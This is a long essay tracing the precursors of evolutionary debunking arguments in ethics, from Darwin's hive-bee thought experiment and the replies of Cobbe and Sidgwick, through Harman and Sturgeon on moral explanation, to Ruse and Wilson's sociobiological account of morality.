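# Precursors of evolutionary debunking in ethics, from Darwin to Ruse and Gibbard

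## Darwin's hive-bees and the dispute over conscience, 1871 to 1876

An evolutionary debunking argument in ethics starts from the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs and concludes that those beliefs are unjustified, or that no objective moral facts correspond to them. Philosophers mostly discuss the versions that Sharon Street and Richard Joyce published in 2006. The parts of the argument are much older, and some go back to Charles Darwin and his Victorian readers.

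The debunking argument begins with the causal claim that people hold their moral beliefs because certain dispositions helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. It adds that this process would have produced those beliefs whether or not they were true, and it draws a sceptical conclusion from the two claims. The conclusion depends mostly on the second claim, because true beliefs have causes too, and showing where a belief came from does not refute it. A woman who reads the time off a stopped clock may be right about the hour, but she loses her reason for trusting the clock when she learns that it has stopped. She would not lose that reason if she learned only that her belief came from a clock.

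How much the conclusion undermines moral judgments depends on what those judgments are. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. It is the usual target, since our beliefs could fail to match such independent facts. *Error theory* holds that moral judgments are untrue because they are attempts to state objective moral facts, and there are none. This is a stronger claim than that they are unjustified, since an unjustified belief, such as one based on a stopped clock, can still be true. *Expressivism* holds that moral judgments express attitudes or the acceptance of norms and do not describe a special kind of fact. Expressivists therefore don't have to explain how evolved beliefs could match such facts, but they still have to explain why one set of attitudes is better than another.

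### Darwin's account of the moral sense

Darwin gave much of a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871) to conscience, which he thought was by far the most important difference between humans and other animals. As far as he knew, nobody had approached the subject purely as natural history. He proposed that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect was about as developed as a human's.

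In Darwin's theory, the social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them and help them, though only within its own group. Memory and reflection then turn these instincts into conscience. Sympathy is always present to some degree, whereas hunger or the desire for revenge is strong only briefly, and a person can hardly recall the feeling afterwards. A man who has stolen food therefore compares a faint memory of hunger with a sympathy he still feels. It seems to him that a stronger instinct gave way to a weaker one, and he feels the dissatisfaction that any thwarted instinct leaves.

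Darwin illustrated his account of conscience with the swallow, which sometimes abandons a late brood when it feels the urge to migrate. If a swallow had a human memory, it would feel an "agony of remorse" after reaching the south, because its nestlings were dying in the cold. Once a community has language, its members can also form a public opinion about how each of them ought to act for the common good, and habit strengthens both the instinct and obedience to that opinion. On this account the word "ought" seems "merely to imply the consciousness of the existence of a persistent instinct", and Darwin thought it hardly a metaphor to say that pointer dogs ought to point.

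Darwin credited natural selection with a large share in producing the social instincts, since communities with many sympathetic members would flourish and rear the most offspring. But selection can also favour hatred between close relatives. Worker-bees kill their brother drones, and in the 1873 New York printing of *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex*, he described the urge to do so as "of service to the community".

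Darwin used the bees to caution that a social animal with a human intellect might not develop the human moral sense. Animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and he thought a sense of right and wrong might vary in the same way. He offered what he called an extreme case, in which people were "reared under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees". Unmarried women would then "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and "no one would think of interfering".

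Darwin went on to say that the bee, or any other social animal, would in the supposed case gain "some feeling of right and wrong, or a conscience". Some of its instincts would be stronger or more enduring than others, it would remember which of them it had followed, and an "inward monitor" would tell it that the other course would have been better. The thinking bee would therefore acquire a conscience in the same way people do and mean the same thing by "ought", differing only in the acts to which it applied the word. Darwin does not suggest here that the bee would be making a mistake.

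Darwin's example is slightly inconsistent, since it begins with human beings reared like hive-bees and ends with bees that think like human beings. Upbringing alone might leave human sympathies in place, whereas a bee would have its own instincts. Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* (2010), points out that Darwin did not distinguish circumstances outside the individual from circumstances inside. For a debunking argument the instincts have to differ, so the example must concern a creature that evolved in a hive rather than one that merely grew up there.

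Darwin drew no sceptical conclusion from this. In the same chapter he called slavery a "great sin" and some rules of conduct absurd, and he distinguished higher moral rules from lower ones. He thought that moral standards had risen as people learned to trace the more distant consequences of their acts, gave up harmful superstitions, and extended their sympathies to all races and finally to animals. He held that the social instincts, helped by intellect and habit, lead naturally to the golden rule, which "lies at the foundation of morality".

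Darwin even proposed as a test of morality the general good of the community, which he defined as the rearing of as many individuals as possible in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect. He argued that because the social instincts of people and animals had developed by the same steps and for the general good, it would be advisable to use the same definition for both. This argument moves from what an instinct developed for to what people ought to aim at, and Darwin did little to defend that inference.

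### Cobbe's charge and Darwin's replies

A serious philosophical attack came within two months. Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904) was an Irish-born moral philosopher and campaigner for women's rights. She held that reason gives people direct knowledge of a moral law binding on every free agent in the universe. She knew Darwin, and according to Alison Stone, in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022), he had eagerly sought her review of the book. Cobbe published it as "Darwinism in Morals" in the *Theological Review*. A notice in *The Spectator* on 15 April 1871 shows that the article appeared that year, although Lillehammer and Darwin date it to 1872, when Cobbe reprinted it in a volume of essays.

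Cobbe objected to Darwin's account of conscience, not to descent from apes, and she found slow evolution a more religious story than creation in six days. If Darwin was right, she wrote, the moral sense "answers to no external or durable, not to say universal or eternal, reality" and is the "provincial prejudice" of one small world, at which better-informed people living on Mars would smile. She thought the triumph of such views would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind", because nobody would heed the reproaches of conscience after learning that they were only the more durable of two instincts reasserting itself.

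Cobbe feared the consequences of these doctrines, but she accepted that people would have to face them if science showed good cause for believing the doctrines. She therefore also argued that the doctrines were false, beginning with Darwin's account of remorse. She objected that Darwin had theorised "as if the world were made of Darwins", when people who injure others usually dislike their victims more than before instead of regaining goodwill towards them.

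Cobbe also described two cases of an accident at sea. In one, a man causes his friend's death while trying to save him, and in the other, a man withholds the means of rescue out of jealousy. The would-be rescuer feels only regret, however deep, while the jealous man feels remorse for the rest of his life. Cobbe thought Darwin's theory could not explain this difference, but she seems to have dismissed it too quickly. Only the jealous man acted on a passing impulse against his social instincts, so the theory does predict that his memory will trouble him in a way the rescuer's will not. Her observation about how people come to feel towards those they have wronged is harder to answer.

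She answered Darwin's hive-bee example by distinguishing moral principles from their application. We know from geometry that a triangle is half of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a given field to know whether it is such a triangle. Likewise, she argued, we know by intuition that we should love our neighbour, but what that requires depends on circumstances. Where nobody needed food, there could be no duty to feed the hungry. She would not have objected if Darwin had meant only that a different life would call for different acts. But she took him to mean that the principles themselves would be transformed or reversed, and she could not see how benevolence, however broadly understood, could include worker-bees killing their brothers.

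In a letter of 14 April 1871, Darwin thanked the journalist John Morley for his review in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, whose remarks on the hive-bee he found an amusing contrast with Cobbe's. He wrote that even in the hive, the great principle of acting for the good of the whole community "would still have held sovereign sway". Emma Darwin gave Cobbe the same answer in a letter that day, and added that her husband had thought of it before he read Morley's piece. In effect, Darwin accepted Cobbe's distinction and put the bees on the harmless side of it, because concern for the community would require a creature living in a hive to kill its brothers.

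Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and utilitarian, reviewed Cobbe's volume in *The Academy* on 15 June 1872. He felt sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" of the population question. Cambridge University Library's catalogue lists part of that issue, including the end of the review, among Darwin's papers.

Darwin replied to both critics in a footnote to the revised *Descent of Man* (1874). He told Sidgwick that people he called savages had solved the same problem by female infanticide, polyandry and promiscuity, so a milder method was doubtful. Cobbe, he wrote, had overlooked the fact that the bee's instincts "have been acquired for the good of the community". As for the knell of virtue, he hoped that few people held their belief in virtue's permanence "on so weak a tenure".

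### Does the good of the community answer Cobbe?

The bees raise what Lillehammer calls the *contingency challenge*, which is that we would have held very different moral beliefs if certain things about us had been different, even with the moral facts unchanged. He distinguishes it from the *inflexibility challenge*, which is that in some circumstances we would go on holding our moral beliefs even if they were mistaken. The stopped clock is open to both challenges. If it had stopped an hour later, it would now show a different time, though the true time would be the same, and it will go on showing the same time whatever the hour. Lillehammer treats these as two aspects of one defect, *tracking failure*, in which beliefs lack a reliable connection to the facts that are supposed to ground them.

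Read in these terms, Darwin's reply to Cobbe is better than it first looks, because he denies that the moral facts stay the same. If the good of the community is what makes an act right, then fratricide really would be right in a hive. The thought experiment would then show moral beliefs changing as they should, as the moral facts change.

The standard could also permit infanticide. As Lillehammer observes, Darwin had just told Sidgwick that some human societies control their numbers by killing infant girls. The logic of his answer obliged him to approve of this practice unless he could show that it had not arisen for the good of the community, and it is not clear that he would have wanted to approve of it, or should have. The first edition makes the difficulty worse, because Darwin had remarked there that people in many places thought infanticide "good for the tribe, or at least not injurious".

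Darwin could have replied that people who practised infanticide were wrong about its benefits, since he blamed much of what he saw as the low morality of such societies on weak reasoning about consequences. That reply depends on a factual claim that might not hold everywhere. It also fails for the hive, where by his own account the killing does serve the community. If the general good is the standard, infanticide is right wherever it serves that good. Condemning it even there requires another standard, which Cobbe had asked for and Darwin had not supplied. He never explained when a change of circumstances justifies a change of moral belief rather than only causing one.

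Cobbe could also have pointed out a gap between why the bee's instinct arose and what the bee believes. The instinct arose because it helped the hive, but the bee need not know this history. It believes that killing its brothers is a sacred duty. The principle Darwin found governing the hive was one that he, as an observer, had used to describe it.

### Sidgwick's argument that every faculty has a history

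In 1876 Sidgwick returned to the subject in the new journal *Mind*, this time challenging the inference itself. He granted the evolutionary premise that the moral faculty must have developed out of something else, since anyone who traces human ancestry back far enough will reach a creature with no moral consciousness. But he argued that all the competing moral principles people have held are then equally derivative, so their derivation cannot separate the true ones from the false.

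Sidgwick denied that the evolutionary history of moral beliefs discredits all of them, because every other faculty has the same kind of history. If a long development were grounds for distrust, we would also have to distrust perception and reasoning, and the sceptic would lose the premises of the sceptical argument. It also doesn't matter when a faculty arrived, since people grasped the truths of higher mathematics long after they had moral beliefs, and nobody doubts the mathematics for that reason. He concluded that evolution, understood in this broad sense, "has little or no bearing upon ethics".

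Sidgwick also explained why his contemporaries cared so much about origins. Under the influence of Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, English writers had come to think of conscience chiefly as an impulse with special authority. That authority seemed to depend on conscience being part of the original constitution of human nature, so evidence that it had developed from something humbler seemed to show that it had no right to that authority. If conscience is a rational grasp of right and wrong, its history should matter no more to the moralist than the history of our perception of space matters to the geometer.

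Lillehammer finds this powerful, but thinks it misses the point. The hive-bee passage raises the worry that the content of our moral beliefs depends on accidents of our evolution, so that they could too easily have been very different, and abominable. The argument does not rely on the mere fact that those beliefs developed. Beliefs about elementary arithmetic or ordinary physical objects seem less open to this worry, because almost any creature would need roughly the same ones to find its way through the world and survive, for instance by counting predators correctly.

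This breaks the parallel Sidgwick relied on, though perhaps not completely. His example was higher mathematics, which was of no obvious use to our ancestors. A defender of Lillehammer's reply would have to say that people reach higher mathematics by reasoning from simpler beliefs that were useful, and a moral realist may ask why moral reasoning could not work in a similar way. How easily our moral beliefs could have been different also matters. Darwin offered the hive as an extreme case, and a very remote possibility is weaker evidence of unreliability than a near one.

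In a later paper Sidgwick came close to conceding the point. He wrote that an apparently self-evident proposition could be discredited by its origin, but only if experience showed that its particular antecedents "are more likely to produce a false belief than a true one". He could not remember having seen anyone try to show this systematically. His condition is a fair account of what a debunker must establish in the middle step of the argument, though it is arguably too demanding. A process unrelated to moral truth would be enough to cause concern, since there are many possible moral codes and, on a realist view, most of them are presumably wrong.

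Sidgwick had another defence available in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he claimed to have found at least three self-evident moral principles: that one ought to aim at one's own good; that the good of any one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other; and that general rules ought to apply impartially. If reason can grasp such principles directly, then a species that evolved in hives and approved of fratricide would have failed to grasp them or to apply them correctly, much as it might have failed to discover geometry, and its failure would give people no reason to doubt the principles they do grasp.

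The Australian utilitarian Peter Singer revived this line of argument a century later, in response to the sociobiology of his day. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he agreed that the capacity to reason evolved for the same biological reasons as other human traits, but held that once people can reason, they can follow objective standards of argument whatever the effect on their genes. Singer accepted that evolution discredits moral feelings that rest on sympathy alone, and he defended what remained by appealing to rational intuitions like Sidgwick's axioms.

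Lillehammer raises three difficulties for this defence. First, the axioms settle very little until someone specifies what the good is, and Sidgwick thought it was happiness while Darwin thought it was health and vigour. A superior bee could accept all three axioms, add Darwin's account of the good, and still kill drones. Second, the axioms conflict in practice. Sidgwick admitted that when a person's own good and the general good diverge, and no afterlife makes up the loss, reason is divided against itself and the choice falls to non-rational impulses, the same impulses whose evolutionary origin was in question. Third, the axioms may not be free of contingency, because the concepts people use to state them keep changing through history, and on one reading of Sidgwick they presuppose some basic facts about human life.

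The axiom of prudence looks especially vulnerable to the inflexibility challenge, because natural selection would tend to make creatures feel they ought to look after themselves whether or not this was true. Impartial concern for strangers is harder to explain away like this, so the defence may protect some of Sidgwick's axioms better than others.

Lillehammer does not think that the failure of the axioms would prove the sceptic right. People can start from the moral beliefs they have, test whether these cohere with one another and with what they learn about their causes, and revise them as they go. He doubts that this procedure would ever lead people to approve of torturing their neighbours for fun. A thinking bee could follow the same procedure from its own starting point. Lillehammer would criticise the bee for causing needless suffering if the hive could survive without the killing, but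 he accepts that people might have to withhold judgment if it could not.

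## Harman's question in 1977 of whether moral facts explain anything

Few philosophers took up the dispute between Darwin, Cobbe and Sidgwick, partly because evolutionary ethics soon became linked with a different project. Herbert Spencer, the most prominent evolutionary moralist in Victorian Britain, wanted to use evolution to support moral claims rather than cast doubt on them. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he argued that conduct gets better as it evolves, because more evolved conduct sustains more life, and life generally brings more pleasure than pain. Critics could use two arguments against him. David Hume had complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how the one follows from the other. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) G. E. Moore used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for defining "good" as a natural property, such as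 being pleasant or more evolved. His *open question argument* was that we can know that something has the property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), Moore's rejection of naturalism shaped moral theory for nearly a century. For much of that time, most English-speaking moral philosophers ignored evolution.

Lillehammer, in *Ethics, evolution and the a priori*, thinks the naturalistic fallacy gets too much of the credit for this. Moore and the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross read Spencer as a hedonist whose basic principle, that pleasure is good, did not depend on biology. They also believed that people know basic moral truths by reflection alone, so no discovery about evolution could overturn them. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross defended moral knowledge much as Sidgwick had, arguing that a self-evident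 truth need only be evident to minds mature enough to grasp it. But he conceded that a man who thinks an act wrong simply because his society forbids it has no sufficient reason for his belief, even though it may be true. Ross did not think all moral beliefs were like this, but in 1977 Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, gave a reason to wonder whether they are.

### The burning cat and the proton

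In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman asks whether we can test moral principles as scientists test theirs. One such principle is that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. This seems right for an emergency room doctor who can save either five patients or one, but wrong for a doctor who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man and giving them his organs. These are thought experiments, which compare a principle with our feelings about imagined cases. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also test their theories against the world.

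Harman allowed that people observe moral facts in one sense. If you round a corner and see children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Your moral views influence what you see, but all observation depends on theory. Even to see that children are burning a cat, you need to know about children, cats and fire. If an observation is any opinion that results directly from perception, then some observations are moral, and we can revise our moral principles when they conflict with what we observe.

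Moral and scientific observations differ in what explains the observer's opinion. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's training partly explains this thought, but it is reasonable to add that a proton passed through the chamber and caused the trail. If the training explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence that a proton was there.

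To explain why you think it is wrong for the children to burn the cat, we may have to assume that they really are burning it and that you can see them. We also have to assume that your moral sensibility condemns such things. Harman saw no obvious reason to also assume that the act really is wrong. A proton can affect the light that reaches a physicist's eye, but the wrongness of an act does not seem able to affect anyone's senses. Moral facts therefore appear to be *explanatorily redundant*, meaning that we do not need them to explain anything we observe or believe.

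An obvious reply is that moral principles do explain things, since the principle that it is wrong to cause needless suffering explains why it is wrong to burn the cat. Harman answered that "observation" can mean either what you observe, here that the act is wrong, or the event of your thinking so. The principle may explain why the act is wrong, but it doesn't seem to explain why you had the thought. In physics the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. In ethics the wrongness of the act doesn't explain the thought. Harman considered a possible exception, in which the children burn the cat because it is wrong, but even then their belief that it is wrong, rather than its wrongness, explains what they do. His argument would hold whether or not moral principles explain particular moral facts, which philosophers still dispute.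 Stamatiadis‑Bréhier (2024), in *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism*, argues that principles explain these facts by unifying them.

Sidgwick had compared ethics with mathematics, and Harman asked whether such a comparison could help defend moral knowledge. Numbers, like wrongness, cannot affect our senses. But physicists rely on mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations indirectly support the mathematics. We never seem to need moral principles to explain what we observe. Anyone who defends moral knowledge by comparing it with mathematical knowledge therefore has to find some other support for ethics, or explain why it needs none.

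Harman's argument does not depend on evolution. He suggested that people perhaps acquire their moral sense from their upbringing, but the argument would work equally well if the moral sense had another source. He thought that the apparent redundancy of moral facts made ethics "problematic" and gave us a reason to take *nihilism* seriously, but he did not conclude that there are no moral facts. By nihilism he meant the doctrine that there are no moral facts, moral truths or moral knowledge.

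### Nihilism or reduction

Harman described *extreme nihilism* as the view that morality is an illusion that we should give up, as an atheist gives up religion. It resembles the error theory that J. L. Mackie published in the same year, although an error theorist need not want to abandon morality. Extreme nihilism implies that slavery is not unjust and that there is nothing wrong with murdering your father. Harman found this hard to accept, but he did not count that as a refutation, since people once found it hard to believe that the earth was round.

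*Moderate nihilism* is a form of expressivism, the kind of theory Allan Gibbard later developed. It holds that moral judgments express feelings or give commands. If it is correct, the failure of moral judgments to explain observations does not count against them, because nobody expects an exclamation like "Alas!" or an order to close the door to explain anything. A moderate nihilist can still condemn slavery. But people also call moral judgments true and say they know they ought to keep a promise, and moderate nihilism conflicts with this way of talking.

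Harman's remaining option, *naturalistic reduction*, keeps moral facts by identifying them with facts of a kind that the sciences could study. The case for nihilism assumes, too strongly in Harman's view, that we can have evidence for a kind of fact only if such facts help explain our observations. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence for them, because they are just facts about individual Americans taken together. Colours may be similar. If scientists could explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and the nervous system, we would conclude that facts about colour somehow consist in facts about those things, and we would still believe that grass is green.

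Harman considered a reduction based on functions and interests. A good watch keeps accurate time, and whether a watch does so is a matter of fact. More generally, perhaps a person ought to do something if and only if it would serve the relevant interests. In the case of Room 306, however, the interests of the five patients conflict with those of the one, and nobody can say precisely how to weigh them to match our judgment that the doctor must spare him. We could redefine "ought" to mean whatever satisfies the most interests, but then the doctor ought to cut him up. Harman thought that anyone who consistently used the word this way would have given up morality in the ordinary sense.

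Harman did not think Moore had ruled out reduction. Someone who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is. At most, the open question argument shows that "good" does not mean the same as any naturalistic term. To show even this, Moore would have to establish that the question stays open for every such term, and William Frankena had objected in 1939 that Moore could not take this for granted.

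Harman still thought that moral facts were worse off than facts about colour or the average citizen. We cannot say exactly how facts about colour reduce to physical facts, but we keep using colours in our explanations, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. The average citizen explains no observations, but we can define the term exactly. As far as Harman could see, moral facts had neither advantage. It always seemed more accurate to explain a moral opinion by the observer's moral views than by what was actually right or wrong. He left the matter there in these opening chapters, though later in the book he favoured a reduction of his own.

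### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell University, answered Harman in "Moral Explanations" (1985). He pointed out that people explain things by moral facts all the time. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) collects several of his examples. We say that Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved. Midshipman Woodworth's being "no damned good" was meant to explain his conduct when he was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped in the mountains of California. Sturgeon also suggested that strong opposition to slavery arose when and where it did partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

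Harman could say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did, and that calling them depraved adds nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon answered that having those beliefs and desires is what made Hitler depraved, so we cannot separate the moral fact from the psychological ones and discard it.

Sturgeon also proposed a test of explanatory relevance, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”* (2009) sets out. If a supposed fact is completely irrelevant to why something happened, the same thing would have happened without it. The test here is whether you would still have judged the children's act wrong if it had not been wrong. This is close to Lillehammer's inflexibility challenge, that we would hold our moral beliefs even if they were mistaken. Sturgeon thought that in this case we usually would not. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other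 way, so to imagine that the children did nothing wrong, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and you would then have formed a different opinion. Someone who hates children might condemn them whatever they did, but Sturgeon thought that most of us pass the test most of the time.

Harman might have had a different comparison in mind, in which the children burn the cat as before and only the wrongness is missing. Sturgeon agreed that you would still think the act wrong. But this comparison requires us to suppose that our basic moral assumptions are badly mistaken, and a physicist whose basic theory was badly mistaken would also go on seeing protons that were not there. Moral facts and protons therefore both fail the test on this reading. Sturgeon concluded that Harman had found no special problem for ethics on either reading.

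The parallel is weaker than Sturgeon suggested. He assumed that moral facts exist and that our moral views are roughly right, and then asked whether moral facts would explain anything. This is a fair answer to Harman's claim that moral facts would be irrelevant even if they existed, but it does little to answer someone who doubts that there are any. A physicist facing a similar doubt could point to successful predictions and new kinds of experiment, whereas a moralist would have to appeal to further moral judgments.

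### Harman's rejoinder and the present dispute

Harman replied in 1986 that passing Sturgeon's test is not enough. He demanded "some account of how the actual wrongness" of an act could help to explain why anyone disapproves of it (quoted in Field 2010, *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety of Moral Realism?*). The account also had to be believable, which ruled out saying that wrongness alters the light reaching the observer's eyes.

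The test is not enough, because a barometer's needle can pass it without causing the storm. If the needle had not dropped, there would have been no storm, because the needle would have stayed up only if the air pressure had. Similarly, a *moral epiphenomenalist* holds that wrongness depends on facts such as the cat's pain, and that these facts alone explain your judgment. They can still agree with Sturgeon that you would have judged differently if the act had not been wrong.

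Sturgeon replied in *Harman on moral explanations of natural facts* (1986). Field reports that Sturgeon agreed that epiphenomenalism is possible but wanted an independent reason to believe it. Biological and psychological facts depend on physical facts much as moral facts are supposed to, yet few people conclude from this that pain never makes anyone cry out. Field still thinks Harman won. Sturgeon's comparison does make it hard to dismiss moral facts merely because they depend on other facts. But biologists and psychologists can often describe in detail how the things they study produce their effects, and Harman had asked for something similar in ethics.

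David Brink, who also defended moral explanations, used a more promising example, apartheid. He argued that racial oppression explains the unrest in South Africa better than any list of particular laws, since there would still have been unrest if the government had oppressed people through somewhat different laws. If so, the moral explanation covers cases that the more detailed one misses.

In *Arguing About Moral Causation*, Baysan (2024) uses a British scandal to illustrate a difficulty with the idea that injustice causes things. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers because of faulty accounting software, and there was public outrage when the story became widely known. We would naturally say that the injustice caused the outrage. Sturgeon thought that the causal power of moral properties was the best evidence that they are natural properties. Baysan argues that the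 most likely defence of this inference assumes that every natural event has a sufficient natural cause and that events do not regularly have a second cause as well. But if the prosecutions and the suffering they brought were enough to cause the outrage, these assumptions leave no causal role for the injustice, unless it is identical with facts of that sort. This is a difficulty for Sturgeon, who held that moral properties are natural but do not reduce to other properties. It is much less serious for a reduction of the kind that Harman had left open.

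How people ordinarily explain things also bears on the dispute, because Harman saw no point, even in practice, in explaining moral opinions by moral facts. *Are ethical explanations explanatory?* reports two studies, with 220 and 293 participants, which found that many people accept ethical explanations of social change. This supports Sturgeon's description of ordinary practice. But participants who believed in moral progress and moral principles were more likely to accept such explanations, so their acceptance may be more a result of believing in moral facts than a reason to believe in them.

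Some realists reject the test. Elizabeth Tropman, in *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism*, considers several reasons for demanding that moral facts explain something and concludes that none reveals a compelling problem for realism. Others continue to defend the view associated with Sturgeon and Brink, now known as Cornell realism. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson replies to Sharon Street's criticism of it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, answers with what he calls a "new open question" challenge. He argues that even if there are moral facts and we know many of them, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

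### Where the moral sensibility comes from

Harman explained moral observations by the observer's moral sensibility but said very little about where that sensibility comes from, which leaves a gap in his argument. A physicist's readiness to see protons is also a fact about the physicist's psychology, but it comes from training that ultimately rests on experiments with real particles. Moral facts might likewise have shaped our moral sensibility at some earlier stage, even if they play no further part when we see the burning cat. If our ancestors discovered that cruelty is wrong and taught this to their children, then upbringing passes on moral knowledge.

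An evolutionary account could close this gap by explaining the sensibility itself without mentioning moral facts. In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter treats Harman's challenge and evolutionary debunking as separate arguments, and they rely on different premises. But an evolutionary account would strengthen Harman's case by tracing the explanation back beyond anyone's upbringing.

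Millum's *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* (2008) gives one such account. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. In Millum's example, each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing. When the same people meet repeatedly, each can do better by cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Millum suggests that guilt, outrage and a readiness to absorb moral rules evolved because they helped people to keep cooperating when cheating was tempting.

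Millum argues against Brink that this account supplies a non-moral category that covers the same cases as Brink's "oppression" and explains the same unrest and moral judgments. But this category does not determine what is morally good. Cooperation can benefit both people even when one gets 15 units from it and the other gets 3, and the biology does not establish whether that division is fair. Millum concludes that the category is not itself a moral one, and that with it we need no further moral facts to explain the unrest and the judgments.

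## Ruse and Wilson in 1986 on objective morality as an illusion

When Harman and Sturgeon were arguing about the burning cat, biologists had already begun to develop an evolutionary account of the moral sense. Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard biologist, suggested in *Sociobiology* (1975) that biologists should take over ethics from philosophers for a time. Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology at the University of Guelph, at first resisted. In *Darwin Made Me Do It*, Ruse (2017) recalls that he began as "a fervent disciple of Moore" who saw a total barrier between facts and values. In a 1979 book on sociobiology, he argued that the evolution of our moral sense does not make morality less objective, any more than the evolution of our eyes makes the things we see unreal.

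J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, reviewed that book favourably but criticised what it said about biology and morality, and Ruse began to change his mind. Ruse presented his new view in several works of the mid-1980s, including the book *Taking Darwin Seriously* (1986) and a paper with Wilson.

Mackie had defended an error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. He also argued that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by their different success in perceiving values. To explain why people believe in objective values anyway, Mackie said that we *objectify* our attitudes, treating a feeling as a quality of the thing that provokes it. Someone disgusted by a fungus, for example,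 may think the fungus is foul in itself. He thought we do this with moral attitudes partly because we want them to have authority over other people. Ruse agreed, and claimed that natural selection had given us this habit.

### How selection could produce a moral sense

Biologists use the word *altruism* for behaviour that helps another organism reproduce but reduces the helper's own reproduction, whatever the motive. One explanation is *kin selection*, which William Hamilton worked out in 1964. A gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives who are likely to have copies of it. Hamilton's condition is that *rb* must be greater than *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Suppose that by helping, you have one fewer child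 and your relative raises three more. If the relative is your sister, *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours helping her. If the relative is your cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, so selection favours not helping.

*Reciprocal altruism*, which Robert Trivers described in 1971, can also lead strangers to help each other. In *Evolution and Morality*, Ruse (1984) gives the example of helping someone while you are healthy, which takes little from you, and receiving help when you are sick, which may benefit you a great deal. The help you receive need not come from the person you helped. People can contribute to a common pool and draw on it later, as they do with insurance.

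Neither mechanism requires a conscience, since ants cooperate without one. Ruse (1986), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, explained why humans might need one by comparing three ways of getting animals to cooperate. Ants follow fixed dispositions, so individuals can't adapt when circumstances change. A colony can survive losing a few ants, but humans put too much effort into raising each child to bear such losses. A superbrain could calculate the benefits of every act, but it would take a lot of resources to grow and be too slow to save a child from a speeding bus. Humans evolved a middle way: feelings of right and wrong that incline us to cooperate without forcing us to. Ruse insisted that these feelings are sincere. A strict upbringing might explain Mother Teresa's kindness without making it any less kind, and he thought the same of an evolutionary explanation.

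Wilson and the physicist Charles Lumsden had used the term *epigenetic rules* for the inherited biases in mental development that lie behind such feelings and make some choices more likely than others. Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, illustrate these rules with phobias. People readily develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but rarely of guns or electric sockets, which are also dangerous but too recent for selection to have prepared us for them. In Ruse and Wilson's account, genes produce such biases, the biases favour some of the choices a culture offers, and people turn the favoured choices into codes through agreement and religious sanction.

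### Colour words and incest

The best evidence for epigenetic rules had little to do with ethics, as Ruse and Wilson acknowledged. They cited a study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch among the Dani of New Guinea, whose language had very few colour words. Rosch taught one group of volunteers invented words for colours centred on blue, green, yellow and red, where the colour words of many other languages cluster. She taught another group words for colours away from those clusters. The first group learned about twice as fast.

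This suggests that human vision influences which words people find easy to learn, but it is not evidence about right and wrong. It is also an awkward model for an illusion, because the Dani were responding to real differences in light. In 2000 Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff looked for a similar advantage among the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea and did not find one. The broader claim that colour words cluster has better support. Paul Kay and Terry Regier found strong clustering in 2003 across 110 languages of non-industrial societies.

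The evidence about incest bears more directly on morality. Children of siblings are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection would favour people who avoided such matings. According to Ruse and Wilson, children who live closely together before the age of about six rarely form strong sexual bonds later, even if they are unrelated and their families want them to marry. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in groups. Among nearly 3,000 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim, Joseph Shepher found only 14 between members of the same group. In Chinese "minor marriages", a family adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she was to marry. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than others.

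Later research has complicated the kibbutz evidence. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised this way for a study published in 2009, and some remembered being attracted to members of their group.

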